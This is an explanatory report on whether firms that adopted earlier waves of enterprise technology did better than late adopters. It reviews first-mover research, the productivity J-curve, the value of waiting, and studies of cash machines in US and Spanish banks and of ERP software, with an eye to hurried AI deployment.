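# Did Early Adopters of Past Enterprise Technology Waves Win? The Evidence and What It Means for Hurried AI Deployment

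## What would count as an early adopter winning?

Enterprise technology is the equipment and software that firms buy to run their operations. Its large waves include cash machines in banks, enterprise resource planning (ERP), the commercial internet, cloud computing and now artificial intelligence. ERP software runs a firm's finance, purchasing, production and staffing from one shared database. Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage and software over the internet. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as reconciling invoices, largely by itself, choosing and taking actions in other software.

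Firms deciding when to buy often hear that late adopters will never catch up. In 2018 the McKinsey Global Institute wrote that the gains of leading AI adopters "may create an insurmountable advantage" (Axios, 2018, *Early AI adopters may gain "insurmountable advantage"*). Part of the support was a survey of 3,031 executives. Among those who called their firms extensive adopters, 71% forecast that their own firms' revenue would grow by more than 10%.

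Consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) now make a milder version of this claim. In *The Second Mover Advantage*, Levin, Tretiakov and Wagner (2026) concede that the earliest adopters of AI often earned a negative return, and they say the best time to invest is 2025 and 2026. They argue that the last movers face "a structural loss of competitiveness that is hard to reverse". But they also write that these companies will get the same capabilities as their competitors at roughly the same cost, which seems to mean that they can catch up.

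### Three claims that sound alike

Discussions of timing tend to run three claims together:

- Firms that adopt a technology do better than firms that never adopt it.
- Early adopters, meaning firms that start using a technology before most of their competitors, do better than late adopters.
- The first company to enter a market with a product beats the companies that enter after it.

Only the comparison of early with late adopters answers the question of whether a firm will pay for waiting.

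Suppose one furniture maker installs an ERP system in 2001, a second installs one in 2006, and a third never does. If the 2001 firm outperforms the firm without ERP, the software is probably worth having. To learn whether adopting early helped, one has to compare the 2001 firm with the 2006 firm. The company that first sold ERP software is a separate case, because what it stands to gain by going first is a place in the software market. Late adopters "never catch up" only if the gap remains after they have had time to learn the system, so a lead in 2007 is not enough evidence.

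*Early adopters of AI will share a global profit pool*, by McKinsey researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review, blurs the first two claims. The researchers collected more than 400 uses of AI in 19 industries and simulated how the technology would spread. In the simulation, companies that took up a full suite of AI tools within five years doubled their normal profits by 2030, and the researchers concluded that waiting much longer could be a costly mistake. But they compared early adopters with non-adopters, not with firms that wait three years and then buy. They acknowledge that waiting sometimes wins where competition is weak.

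BCG's own surveys have a related problem. In *The Widening AI Value Gap*, Apotheker, Beauchene and colleagues (2025) graded about 1,250 firms on their AI maturity and put 5% in a top group, described as consistently generating substantial value from AI. They report that this group's revenue grew 1.7 times as fast as that of the bottom 60%, and they credit companies in it that "moved early". If BCG picked this group partly for its results, the group would have good results regardless of when its members started using AI.

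### Which yardstick, and over how many years

Market share is the easiest outcome to measure, and most studies use it. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, regard profit as the more meaningful reward. A firm can gain market share by cutting prices and end up poorer. Productivity, the output a firm gets from its labour and capital, can rise in every firm in an industry without making any of them richer, if competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers. Share prices move when investors change their expectations, so a jump on the day a firm announces a new system reflects a forecast made before anyone has used it. Survival is harder to manipulate but crude, because a start-up that sells itself to a larger rival at a good price counts as not surviving, even though its founders may have planned to sell.

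Whether early movers won can depend on how winning is measured. *Order of Market Entry* (Kalyanaram, Robinson and Urban, 1995), a review of studies of sellers, found that earlier entrants had larger market shares in packaged consumer goods and anti-ulcer drugs. A later entrant's share, divided by the first entrant's, roughly equals one over the square root of its place in the order of entry, so the second firm gets about 71% of the pioneer's share, the third 58% and the fourth half. But the review also found, more tentatively, that order of entry had no relation to long-term survival.

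The length of the study matters just as much, and for technology that a firm buys, the productivity J-curve is a specific reason why. The J-curve is explained below, after two errors that can make an early adopter look like a winner when it isn't, whichever yardstick is used.

### Selection effects and survivorship bias

A selection effect arises when firms that were already stronger are more likely to adopt early. Suppose there are 100 firms, half of them well run and growing at 8% a year, and half badly run and growing at 2%. A new technology arrives that has no effect on growth. Forty of the well-run firms buy it early, because they have the cash and staff to try things, and so do ten of the badly run ones. The 50 early adopters now grow at 6.8% a year on average and the other 50 at 3.2%. A survey would accurately show early adopters growing about twice as fast, even though the technology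 did not cause the difference.

Early entry and success can also cause each other. Lieberman and Montgomery give the example of Samsung, which led successive generations of memory chips by using the high profits it earned at the start of each one to enter the next one early. To get around this problem, researchers can compare firms that were equally strong beforehand, or follow each firm from before it adopted. Cirik and Makadok proposed in 2023 that researchers studying pioneers should ask what the pioneer would have earned had it not gone first, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, a 2026 retrospective on the field. Researchers can't observe that figure directly, so they have to estimate it using a model or a well-matched comparison firm.

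Survivorship bias arises when failed firms are missing from the data. Suppose ten firms adopt early. Five fail, losing $10 million each, and the other five make $12 million each. Ten more firms adopt late and make $3 million each. A researcher who surveys only the firms still in business will find that early adopters earned four times as much as late ones. If the failed firms are included, early adopters made an average of $1 million, less than the late adopters. The error is easy to make because, as Lieberman notes in his encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage*, data may reach back only as far as the first firm that succeeded. Studies of purchased technology can have a less obvious form of this bias, since a survey of a system's current users will miss firms that installed it, abandoned it and stayed in business.

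### The productivity J-curve

Selection and survivorship usually make early adopters look better than they are, but the J-curve can make them look worse. The J-curve is a fall in measured performance just after adoption, followed by a rise as the firm reorganises around the technology. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) traces this pattern to work that is missing from firms' accounts. A firm that buys a major new technology must also train its people, redesign its processes and give managers time to learn what the technology is good for. This work uses paid hours and builds something of lasting value, but no balance sheet lists it as an asset.

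Their argument starts from the standard way of measuring productivity for a whole economy:

growth of output = (capital's share × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour) + growth of total factor productivity

Total factor productivity growth is the output growth that capital and labour do not account for. In the early years, firms divert workers and machines to building know-how. Statisticians count those workers and machines as inputs but do not count the know-how as output, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later, the know-how helps produce goods that statisticians do count, but they still leave it out of the inputs, so measured growth is too high. The error disappears when investment settles down.

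Put in terms of one firm, the mechanism is simple enough. A company has 100 workers and produces $10 million a year, or $100,000 per worker. In the year it installs a new system, ten of the workers do nothing but retrain colleagues and rewrite procedures. Output drops to $9 million and measured productivity to $90,000, although the company has also made itself an asset that may be worth $1 million or more. Four years on, all 100 workers are back at their ordinary jobs in a better-organised company, producing $120,000 each. Suppose a rival waits and installs the same system in year five, with exactly the same dip and recovery:

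| Output per worker | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 7 | Year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts in year 1 | $100,000 | $90,000 | $105,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Adopts in year 5 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 | $105,000 | $120,000 |

In a study that ended in year one, the early adopter would look like a loser. In a study that ended in year five, it would look a third more productive than its rival, but that would exaggerate its advantage because it would be at its best while the rival was still in the middle of installation. By year nine, the rival has caught up. The early adopter has no permanent lead, but it had several years of higher productivity and keeps whatever profit it made in them.

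The numbers in the table are invented, and real late adopters need not follow the same path. Better software and experienced consultants may make adoption easier for them. But it may also be harder if they try to catch up quickly. In the model of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the faster a firm invests, the more output it gives up for each extra unit of investment, so it cannot quickly copy what a competitor spent years building. This is a reasonable argument for starting early, but also one against rushing, since any firm that hurries loses more output this way.

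Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimated that counting the hidden investments that accompanied computer hardware and software would raise US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure. This estimate covers the whole economy and does not compare early adopters with late ones. The J-curve also can't help a manager tell in the first year whether a project is in its dip or has failed, because both look the same in the accounts. Measured J-curves for AI are only now beginning to appear.

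### What happened to the pioneers

Marketing and strategy scholars have debated timing for decades, mostly for companies entering markets rather than buying technology. Their findings therefore cannot tell a bank when to buy software. They do show how much of the apparent reward for being early can disappear when researchers correct the errors above.

Early studies found that pioneers did very well. Much of this work used PIMS, a database in which companies reported on their own business units. Pioneers in it had an average market share of about 29%, and almost half of them were market leaders. But PIMS covered only surviving businesses, and 52% of the firms in it classed themselves as pioneers, including direct competitors in the same product category. Self-classification is still used in McKinsey's *Why accelerated resource allocation matters in the age of AI*, where "first movers" are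 organisations whose own staff describe them that way.

Instead of surveys, Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, used some 450 articles and 125 books written at the time, covering 50 product categories. They identified the firm that first sold each product and traced what happened to it. In the 36 categories with full enough records, 47% of pioneers had failed, meaning that their original brand was no longer sold in that category. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, or 19% with the failures excluded. Leaving out failed pioneers therefore explains about half of the gap between 10% and the roughly 30% in the older data, and Golder and Tellis attributed the rest mainly to surveys that had named the wrong firm as pioneer. Only four of the 36 pioneers, 11%, still led their markets. Chux was selling disposable diapers in 1950, eleven years before Pampers.

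They also identified "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when each market began to grow quickly. These firms had entered 13 years after the pioneers on average, only 8% of them had failed, and they held 28% of their markets. These figures don't prove that entering later is better, although people often cite them as proof. Golder and Tellis selected the early leaders for their success, so the comparison leaves out the many later entrants that did not succeed. The figures do show that a firm could enter years after the pioneer and still become the market leader.

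The study has other weaknesses. Golder and Tellis measured market share and survival but not profit, and they acknowledge that some pioneers may have earned a good return before they failed. Their definition of a market is also open to dispute. They treat 3M's Thermofax as the pioneer in copying machines and Xerox as a latecomer, whereas Lieberman and Montgomery count Xerox as the pioneer of plain-paper copiers. Golder and Tellis can fairly reply that if every narrow subcategory counts as a market, its leader can always be called its pioneer, and no evidence could count against the theory that pioneers have an advantage.

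Four years later, VanderWerf and Mahon (1997) published *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage*, a statistical analysis of earlier studies that examined which research methods were associated with finding an advantage. Tests that used market share were far more likely to find one than tests that used profitability or survival. So were tests that ignored how strong the entrants were as competitors, which is the selection effect again. Their data suggested that tests that avoided every practice they questioned would find an advantage no more often than chance would produce. Unlike Golder and Tellis, they found little evidence that leaving out firms that did not survive affects the results. Both may be right, since a bias can inflate the size of an advantage without changing whether a test detects one.

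Long-run profit is the most interesting measure of winning. *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?* (Boulding and Christen, 2003) found that business units that were first to market made more profit than later entrants for about 12 to 14 years and less after that. Pioneers had an advantage with customers, but their higher costs outweighed it. Patents, a strong market position and customers who are slow to learn about alternatives could together make the profit advantage last. The data came from PIMS, whose pioneers are survivors and self-described. They should therefore look better than pioneers in general, which makes their long-run disadvantage more striking. The early profits are still worth a lot, because at a discount rate of 10%, a dollar of profit in year 13 is worth 29 cents today. A firm could sensibly accept a later disadvantage in exchange for them.

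Marvin Lieberman, whose 1988 paper with Montgomery popularised the term "first-mover advantage", has never published an empirical study of it. He once tried to study dot-com companies, but gave up over questions such as whether a firm that enters two days after another also counts as first. He told UCLA Anderson Review in 2026 that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", and that researchers still haven't solved the problem of data that leave out pioneers that failed. He accepts that being first is better in some circumstances. He thinks large established firms should probably be fast followers, entering soon after the pioneers and learning from their mistakes, while small start-ups have little choice but to pioneer. He does not think anyone should aim to be a late follower.

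## When does adopting first pay, and what did cash machines show?

In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Lieberman and the marketing scholar David Montgomery named three ways a company can benefit from entering a market first. It can gain a technological lead by learning faster than others or winning a patent. It can secure scarce assets, such as raw materials or good locations, before others do. And its customers may find it costly to switch to a later entrant. Ten years later, they added network effects, which arise when a product becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. They think people should be suspicious of anyone who cites a first-mover advantage without naming a plausible mechanism.

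Each mechanism needs checking again for a firm that buys a cash machine or an accounting system, because its competitors can order the same product from the same vendor a month later.

### What is left when every rival can buy the same product

A buyer rarely has a technological lead, because the vendor owns the patents and wants to sell to the buyer's competitors. The buyer can develop skill in using the product, but that skill tends to spread to competitors. Lieberman and Montgomery cite the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of what it had cost the pioneer, and had duplicated 60% of such innovations within four years. Those figures are for companies that make things. Know-how about a purchased system probably spreads faster, since the vendor's installers and consultants carry lessons from one customer to the next. Some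 of it spreads more slowly, though, because a firm that hires an experienced consultant may still have to reorganise its own departments, which takes time.

Scarce assets are a better prospect, as long as the technology needs something that vendors can't simply produce more of. If it works much better in certain places, such as a shop front opposite a railway station, or needs specialists who are hard to hire, an early adopter can take them first. However, Lieberman writes in his encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* that taking resources early is appealing in theory but seldom gives a large advantage in practice.

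Switching costs can work for or against an early adopter. If the firm's customers use the technology themselves, they may get used to it and find it a nuisance to leave. A payroll system has no such effect, because customers never see it. The adopter can also become tied to its own supplier. Lieberman and Montgomery list staff training, add-on software and contracts designed to make leaving expensive among the things that tie buyers to a seller. An early adopter pays for all of these, and it may pay for them on a first version that later buyers avoid.

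Network effects usually benefit the vendor, or all of its customers equally, rather than the customer who bought first. They also create a risk that an early buyer will choose a standard that loses. The broadcaster CBS introduced a colour television system that failed largely because existing black-and-white sets could not receive its broadcasts, and colour took off only when RCA offered a compatible system.

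So most of what protects a pioneering seller does not protect a pioneering buyer. But an advantage can last even when rivals can copy it. Money market mutual funds are about as easy to imitate as any product, yet Richard Makadok found in 1998 that the first fund of its kind had an average market share of 29.2%, against 19.2% for the second and 5.7% for the third. In Trondheim, Norway, researchers studying discount grocery chains found that the earliest kept an edge with shoppers even though the stores were essentially similar. Both results concern sellers, and neither is about profit, but they suggest that people often stay where they started. That matters for any technology that a firm's customers use directly.

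Going first also has disadvantages, and most of them fall on buyers. Latecomers can copy what worked, they know more about which version of the technology will win, and they have no old equipment to protect. Early adopters fund the vendor's learning as well as their own, and the other products the technology needs may not be ready. Adner and Kapoor (2010) studied the makers of photolithography tools, which print circuits onto chips. Firms that were early with a new generation of tools did badly when outside suppliers had not yet solved problems with the masks and chemicals the tools needed.

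### How the pace of change matters

How long an advantage lasts depends partly on how quickly the market and the technology change. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued in Harvard Business Review in 2005 that pioneers are more likely to thrive when the market evolves slowly and the technology does not advance much. They gave the full theory in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory* (2007), which treats the speed of the market and the speed of the technology as separate conditions, each of which can strengthen or disable the mechanisms above.

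Combining the two speeds gives four cases. When both are slow, as with Scotch tape, the pioneer has time to build a name and nobody overtakes it with something better. When the market grows quickly but the technology is stable, as with sewing machines, a pioneer that can afford to expand may keep its lead. When the technology moves quickly and the market slowly, as with early digital cameras, the pioneer sells few units before a better product appears. When both are fast, as with personal computers, the pioneer may lead for a while but is very unlikely to stay ahead. Consistent with this theory, a 2016 study of European mobile operators found that the companies that had pioneered second-generation networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when third-generation networks arrived.

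A buyer can use the same reasoning. If a technology is changing slowly, a firm that waits five years will get roughly the machine the early adopter already has, so the early adopter loses nothing by buying first. If it is changing quickly, the firm that waits gets a better machine, often for less money, while the early adopter has to keep the old one or buy a new one.

### The value of waiting, and the fear of being beaten to it

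Suppose that a firm could adopt a technology today and expects to make a profit on it. The usual advice is to go ahead. In 1986 the economists Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel showed that this can be wrong if the firm cannot get its money back afterwards and could instead decide later, when it knows more. By adopting today, it gives up the chance to see how things turn out, and that chance is worth something. The rule becomes:

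adopt now only if V − I > W

Here V is the expected value of the benefits, I is the cost, and W is the value today of keeping the decision open. The usual advice amounts to assuming that W is zero.

W can be large. *Investment under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on this idea, models a project whose value drifts up and down unpredictably. If the interest rate is 4%, the project pays out 4% of its value each year, and that value fluctuates by around 20% a year, a firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. More uncertainty raises that threshold. But W is small if waiting would teach the firm nothing and the price is not falling.

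In this model nobody else can take the opportunity away. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1985) asked what happens when someone can. They imagined two identical firms and a technology that gets cheaper over time. Whichever firm adopts first earns more until the other one follows. Both would like to wait for a lower price, but both would also like to be first. If one plans to adopt in year five, the other does better by adopting in year four, so the first firm moves its plan to year three, and so on. The dates stop moving forward when:

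L(t) = F(t)

L(t) is what a firm earns if it adopts first, at date t. F(t) is what it earns if it lets the other firm adopt at date t and then follows at the time that suits it best. When the two are equal, neither firm has a reason to move any earlier. The first adopter then does no better than the second, because it adopted so early, and at so high a price, that the cost used up the whole advantage of being first. Fudenberg and Tirole found that this equality need not hold with more than two firms. They also found that if the gain from being first is small enough, both firms can adopt late together.

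Pre-emption is a good reason to hurry only when the first adopter can take something its rivals then can't have. Two banks that want the same street corner are in the kind of race Fudenberg and Tirole describe. Both banks can buy the same accounting software, so there is no such race for it unless having it first wins customers who would not return to the other bank.

### An example with numbers

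A simple example, with invented figures and no discounting, can be used to compare the two pressures. A firm can adopt a technology now for $10 million. The technology has an even chance of working and returning $4 million a year for six years; otherwise it returns nothing. The firm can also wait a year. By then other firms' experience will have shown whether the technology works, the price will have fallen to $8 million, and five years of returns will be left.

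| Net gain, $ million | Technology works | Technology fails | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 24 − 10 = 14 | −10 | 2 |
| Wait a year | 20 − 8 = 12 | 0 | 6 |

Adopting now has an expected gain of $2 million, but waiting has an expected gain of $6 million because the firm pays only if the technology works. Waiting costs the firm an expected $2 million in first-year returns. It saves an expected $1 million through the lower price and $5 million because the firm learns whether the technology works before buying it and so avoids a system that fails.

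Adopting now is better only if going first brings a gain, beyond the extra year of returns, that a later adopter can't get. Call this gain X, and suppose the firm receives it only if the technology works. Adopting now is then better if 2 + ½X > 6, so X must be more than $8 million, which is an extra third on top of the $24 million that the technology returns anyway.

The answer depends heavily on how likely the technology is to work. If the firm were more than five-sixths sure that it would, it should adopt now even if X were zero, because it would learn little by waiting. Discounting does not strengthen the case for adopting early. At a discount rate of 10% a year, adopting now has an expected loss of about $1.3 million and waiting has an expected gain of about $3.3 million, so X must be worth about $9.1 million in today's money for adopting now to match waiting.

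The case for waiting depends on two assumptions. One is that another firm will go first, since nobody learns anything if every firm waits. The other is that what works for other firms will work for this one. A firm that doubts this may have to find out for itself, perhaps with a trial that costs much less than $10 million.

Suppose the system can also cause an accident that costs $20 million, such as a leak of customers' records. The chance of such an accident is 2% if a firm installs the system carefully and 10% if it rushes. Any firm that adopts runs this risk, whether or not the technology turns out to be useful. A firm that rushes to adopt now has an expected accident cost of $2 million, which reduces its expected gain to zero. A firm that waits and takes care adopts only half the time, so its expected accident cost is $0.2 million and its expected gain is $5.8 million. X must now exceed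 $11.6 million.

Most of that increase comes from haste. If the early adopter took as much care as the late one, X would only need to exceed $8.4 million. Careful installation lowers the expected cost of an accident by $1.6 million, so it is worth up to that much to the early adopter. A firm can adopt early without being hasty, provided the checks don't take so long that it loses any advantage of being first.

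### What happened to the American banks that went first

To tell whether X is ever that large, researchers need to know when each firm adopted a technology and how it did for many years afterwards. Few data sets contain both. Data on banks are an exception, and the best evidence is on cash machines, or automated teller machines (ATMs).

Dos Santos and Peffers (1995), in *Rewards to Investors in Innovative Information Technology Applications*, followed 2,534 U.S. banks from 1971 to 1983. Banks that installed their first cash machine between 1971 and 1973 gained market share and kept it for a long time, while those that installed their first between 1974 and 1979 gained none. Early adoption also brought a lasting increase in income.

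A bank that waited a few years missed the opportunity, even though most people had probably not yet used a cash machine. That would make sense if customers switched banks to get a machine their old bank lacked, since that reason to switch disappears once several banks in town have one.

Peffers's doctoral thesis, *Information technology impact on performance*, matched the year in which each of more than 3,000 banks first installed a cash machine with financial records from the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The effects on performance came more than four years after adoption. The earliest adopters gained the most in market share and overall performance, and only they became more efficient. Among them, the largest banks gained the most market share and income.

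Peffers and Dos Santos (1996), in *Performance effects of innovative IT applications over time*, then tracked how the gains changed up to 1984. The gains were very small at first and grew rapidly after a few years, and the earliest adopters again did better than later ones. The researchers pointed out that a study comparing banks soon after installation could easily have found no benefit, even where the eventual benefit was large. The pattern resembles the J-curve, but they describe a slow start rather than an initial fall.

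Their explanation is learning. Staff and customers gradually find out how to get the most from a new system, and the bank adapts the system and its own procedures. Banks that start later have to go through much the same process, so they stay behind while it lasts.

An earlier American study, *The Effects of Early Adoption of Information Technology* (Dos Santos and Peffers, 1991), found that early adopters of cash machines gained market share in states with certain banking regulations. Many states then restricted how many branches a bank could open, and early adopters may have gained because machines let them serve people they could not reach with a branch. If so, part of their gain came from the law rather than the technology.

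A bigger difficulty is that a bank that started in 1971 probably had more machines by 1983 than a bank that started in 1979. The early banks might have done better because they were early or because they had more machines. If the number of machines was the reason, the late banks could catch up by buying more.

### What happened in Spain

Gómez and Palomas (2024), in *The Returns to Early Adoption of Information Technologies*, tried to separate these two explanations by studying Spanish savings banks from 1988 to 2004. All 76 banks had at least one cash machine by 1988, so the study never compares banks that had the technology with banks that did not. It counts 11 banks as early adopters because they were already operating a machine in 1981, when the whole sector had only 169, or one for every 52 branches.

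They measured success by return on assets, meaning profit before tax as a percentage of everything the bank owns. The average was 1.09%. They controlled for each bank's permanent characteristics and whatever affected all banks in a given year, as well as size, local competition, lending risk, running costs, the share of branches in rural areas and the share of staff working in IT. They then estimated how much return on assets rose as a bank installed more machines per branch, and whether it rose more for early adopters.

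It did. An extra machine per branch added 0.192 percentage points for a late adopter and 0.431 points for an early one. That allows the early adopter's extra return to be split in two:

extra return = (0.431 − 0.192) × late adopter's machines per branch + 0.431 × (early adopter's machines per branch − late adopter's)

The term before the plus sign is what the early adopter would still earn if late adopters had the same number of machines, so it is the reward for adopting first. The rest is the reward for having more machines, which disappears once the late adopters have installed as many.

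| Years | Machines per branch, early | Machines per branch, late | Extra return on assets (points) | Due to order | Due to extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–91 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.160 | 0.122 | 0.039 |
| 1992–95 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.236 | 0.193 | 0.043 |
| 1996–99 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 0.289 | 0.246 | 0.043 |
| 2000–04 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 0.331 | 0.301 | 0.030 |

By the last period the late adopters had nearly as many machines per branch, and the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. But more than twenty years after they had started, the early adopters were still earning an extra 0.331 percentage points of return, 91% of it due to the order of adoption. The full gain is about 30% of the average bank's return, or about €3.3 million a year for a bank with €1 billion of assets.

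Gómez and Palomas argue that learning cannot explain this, because the late adopters had plenty of time to learn. This does not really contradict Peffers and Dos Santos, whose data end in 1984, when adopters could still have been learning. Early adopters may have led at first because of learning and later for some other reason.

The Spanish figures use a single estimate of the gain per machine for the whole period, so the extra return in the table was bound to rise as banks installed more machines. The study is therefore better evidence that early adopters had an advantage than that the advantage grew. The estimate is also imprecise because there were only 11 early adopters. Its standard error implies a plausible range of about 0.04 to 0.44 points per machine per branch.

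Selection could also bias the results if early adopters were improving faster than other banks for some unrelated reason. Because the number of machines was rising everywhere throughout these years, the method might attribute that improvement to the machines. The method does allow for permanent differences between banks, so the results would not be biased if early adopters had always been better run.

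Gómez and Palomas tried several methods to deal with selection, and in each the bonus for early adopters was positive and at least marginally significant, between 0.18 and 0.32 points. They judged the remaining risk from unmeasured factors to be moderate. Oddly, the benefit for late adopters was less secure, and in most of these checks it shrank to a figure that could easily be zero.

Together, the cash machine studies support the view that adopting early pays. They compare early and late adopters in two countries over more than thirty years, and the Spanish study measures profit as well as market share. The early adopters' advantage was large and lasted long after the slower banks had caught up on equipment.

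### Why it worked for cash machines

Neither pair of researchers established why early adopters gained an advantage. In Spain it came from higher income rather than lower costs. In the United States it came partly from market share, although the earliest adopters also became more efficient. Both findings suggest that the advantage came mainly through customers. Customers use cash machines themselves, usually near where they live or work. Someone who opens an account because of a convenient machine has to move their salary and regular payments in order to leave, so they have no reason to switch when a rival installs the same machine two years later.

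The explanation with the least support is that early banks won by taking the good sites, which for now is a conjecture. In Spain almost all the machines were at the banks' own branches, so installing one did not usually give a bank a new location. Gómez and Palomas tested whether banks with more urban branches got more out of their machines and found no significant difference. They also found none for IT staff, the size of a bank's own network of machines, or bank size, which they used as a stand-in for reputation. The site test was crude, since it only separated towns of fewer than 10,000 people from larger ones and could not identify a bank with the best corner in Madrid. Sites may have mattered more in American states that limited branches.

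Slow change in the technology probably helped early adopters. Between 1988 and 2004 people used cash machines mainly to withdraw money and check a balance, and the machines did both in much the same way throughout, so a bank that bought late did not get a much better machine. This fits Suarez and Lanzolla's theory, but the 1970s fit it less well. The earliest cash machines were not connected to the bank's records, and some just exchanged a token for a fixed sum. Machines that could give a customer real-time service appeared only in the late 1970s. The American banks that started in 1971 must have had to replace their equipment, but they still kept their market share.

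Banks that bought cash machines first did well, but Lieberman and Montgomery describe how Docutel, the pioneer among American manufacturers of the machines, lost its position when banks turned to computer systems that could transfer funds electronically.

Having a cash machine did not set a bank apart for long. Bátiz-Lazo, in *A Business and Technological History of the ATM in the United Kingdom*, describes how British banks first saw this kind of technology as a possible source of competitive advantage and later as a minimum requirement. A bank that never bought a machine would have been in serious trouble. That is a good reason to adopt eventually, but it is little help in deciding whether to adopt in 1971 or 1981.

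The last reason early adoption paid is that cash machines worked. Researchers chose to study them because they had become important, and Dos Santos and Peffers explicitly asked whether first movers in *successful* applications are rewarded for the risks they take. They were therefore measuring X in the example above, the extra gain if the technology works. A bank in 1971 could not know that cash machines would work. To judge whether adopting early was a good bet at the time, one would also have to count the banks that were early with technologies since forgotten.

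Gómez and Palomas are cautious about applying their results elsewhere. They expect learning to matter more for complicated technologies than for cash machines. They also note that some systems are used only inside the firm, whereas others involve customers and can affect the firm's reputation or make it harder for customers to leave. A new general ledger may be as useful to a bank as a cash machine, but it won't attract new customers.

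## Did early adopters of ERP software win?

Customers rarely see a firm's ERP system, so if early adopters gained an advantage, it was probably because the software made them run better than competitors that had not yet installed it.

### Why firms bought ERP and what it took to install

Until the 1990s most large companies ran on separate programs that they had added one at a time. According to Markus and Tanis (2000), in *The Enterprise System Experience*, staff typed the same data into several systems, the systems often disagreed, and companies struggled to combine sales or production figures with the accounts. Boeing had 14 systems for listing the parts in its products and 30 for controlling work on the factory floor. With ERP, a single sales order could update the stock and financial records without anyone retyping it. One company cut its accounting staff by 70% after installing ERP.

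Other companies mainly wanted to get rid of ageing systems that were expensive to maintain. Many of those systems stored the year as two digits and might have treated 2000 as 1900, so their owners had to repair or replace them before 2000. By 1998 about 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion had installed ERP.

Firms buy ERP software ready-made, but they first have to configure it by filling in tables that describe their products, customers, accounts and procedures. They also have to clean up old data and move it into the new system, connect the older systems they are keeping, test everything and train the staff. Modifying the software causes trouble later, so people often have to change how they work to suit it. After all this, the firm switches the system on for daily work, on a date called go-live.

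*Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (Hitt, Wu and Zhou, 2002) put the cost of a typical installation at about $15 million, of which software licences made up about 16% and outside consultants 60%. Installation took 21 months on average, and benefits began after 31 months. A firm that started a project in 1996 would therefore usually have seen no benefit until 1998 or 1999.

### Adopters and non-adopters

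SAP, the German company that sold the most widely used ERP system, gave Hitt and colleagues an unusually good source: its record of every licence for that system that its American arm sold between 1986 and 1998. They matched the buyers with the accounts of companies listed on US stock markets and compared about 350 adopters with all the other listed companies. One of the three researchers was also his university's liaison with SAP.

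ERP adopters had higher sales per employee, higher profit margins and a higher return on assets. They were between 2.3% and 4.2% more productive, and investors valued them about 13% more highly than non-adopters with the same assets. Among the largest companies, the gap in value shrank to less than 3% after adjusting for how much computer equipment each one owned.

These figures reflect which companies bought ERP more than what it did for them. Hitt and colleagues counted a company as an adopter in every year of their data, so a company that installed SAP's software in 1997 also counted as an adopter in 1988. Most of the data came from before or during installation, and Hitt and colleagues concluded that stronger companies tended to adopt, which is the selection effect again.

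Hitt and colleagues also compared each adopter with itself over time, which is more informative. Productivity rose by 3.6% during installation and fell by 4.7% once it was complete. The average company ended up 1.1% less productive than when it started, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The drop after completion looks like part of a J-curve, but the earlier rise does not. The researchers suggest that productivity rose early because companies switched on parts of the system, and started cutting stock and suppliers, well before they declared the project finished.

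Their data ended too soon to show whether productivity recovered. Investors seem to have expected it to, because the average adopter's market value was 7.9% higher at completion than before the project began. But that was a forecast, made in or before 1998. *ERP Systems Implementation And Firm Performance* provides more direct evidence of a recovery. It matched adopters with similar firms and found that the adopters did better in the two years after completion.

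Companies that installed more ERP modules were not always more productive. Those that installed only the core manufacturing and finance modules were no more productive than non-adopters. Those that added human resources were about 8% more productive on one measure, and those that installed every group of modules had a slightly smaller advantage. Hitt and colleagues think that very broad installations may become too complex to be worth it.

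All of this concerns whether to install ERP rather than when.

### Buying a system and using it

The date a company adopted ERP can vary by several years, depending on how a study defines adoption. Scientific-Atlanta, a supplier of broadband equipment, decided to buy an ERP system in 1992, purchased one in December 1994, began installing it in July 1995, switched on the first part in April 1996 and had all of it running in January 1997.

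Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2006), in *Which Came First, IT or Productivity?*, used separate purchase and go-live dates to test whether ERP improves performance or whether successful firms simply buy more software. If successful firms buy more, they should already be doing well at the time of purchase. If the software helps, performance should be better after go-live. The data covered 623 large US firms, all customers of one vendor, from 1998 to 2005.

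The table gives the approximate percentage by which firms differed from others in the same industry and year. A higher inventory turnover means a firm sells its stock faster.

| Measure | At purchase | After go-live |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per employee | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| Inventory turnover | 4.0 | 15.2 |
| Sales relative to assets | 4.9 | 16.6 |
| Sales relative to unpaid customer bills | −4.1 | 9.5 |
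| Return on assets | −0.4 | −4.4 |
| Profit margin | 0.5 | −7.0 |

None of the differences at purchase was statistically significant. After go-live, firms that used ERP sold more per employee, moved stock faster and collected payments sooner, all by statistically significant margins. The differences in the two profit measures were not significant, so there is no sign that the efficiency gains made these firms more money. The running costs of the system may have offset the savings, or competition may have led firms to pass them on to customers.

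Every firm in the data was a customer of the vendor, so firms that had gone live in a given year were compared with firms that had not yet bought, were still installing or had given up. This is closer to a comparison of early and late users than anything in Hitt and colleagues' study, but it does not show whether firms that went live later caught up.

It also doesn't rule out a selection effect after purchase. Some firms that bought ERP never went live. If badly run firms were more likely to abandon their projects, the firms that finished would look better even if the software did nothing. Aral and colleagues have good evidence that strong performance did not lead firms to buy ERP, but strong management may still have helped them finish installing it.

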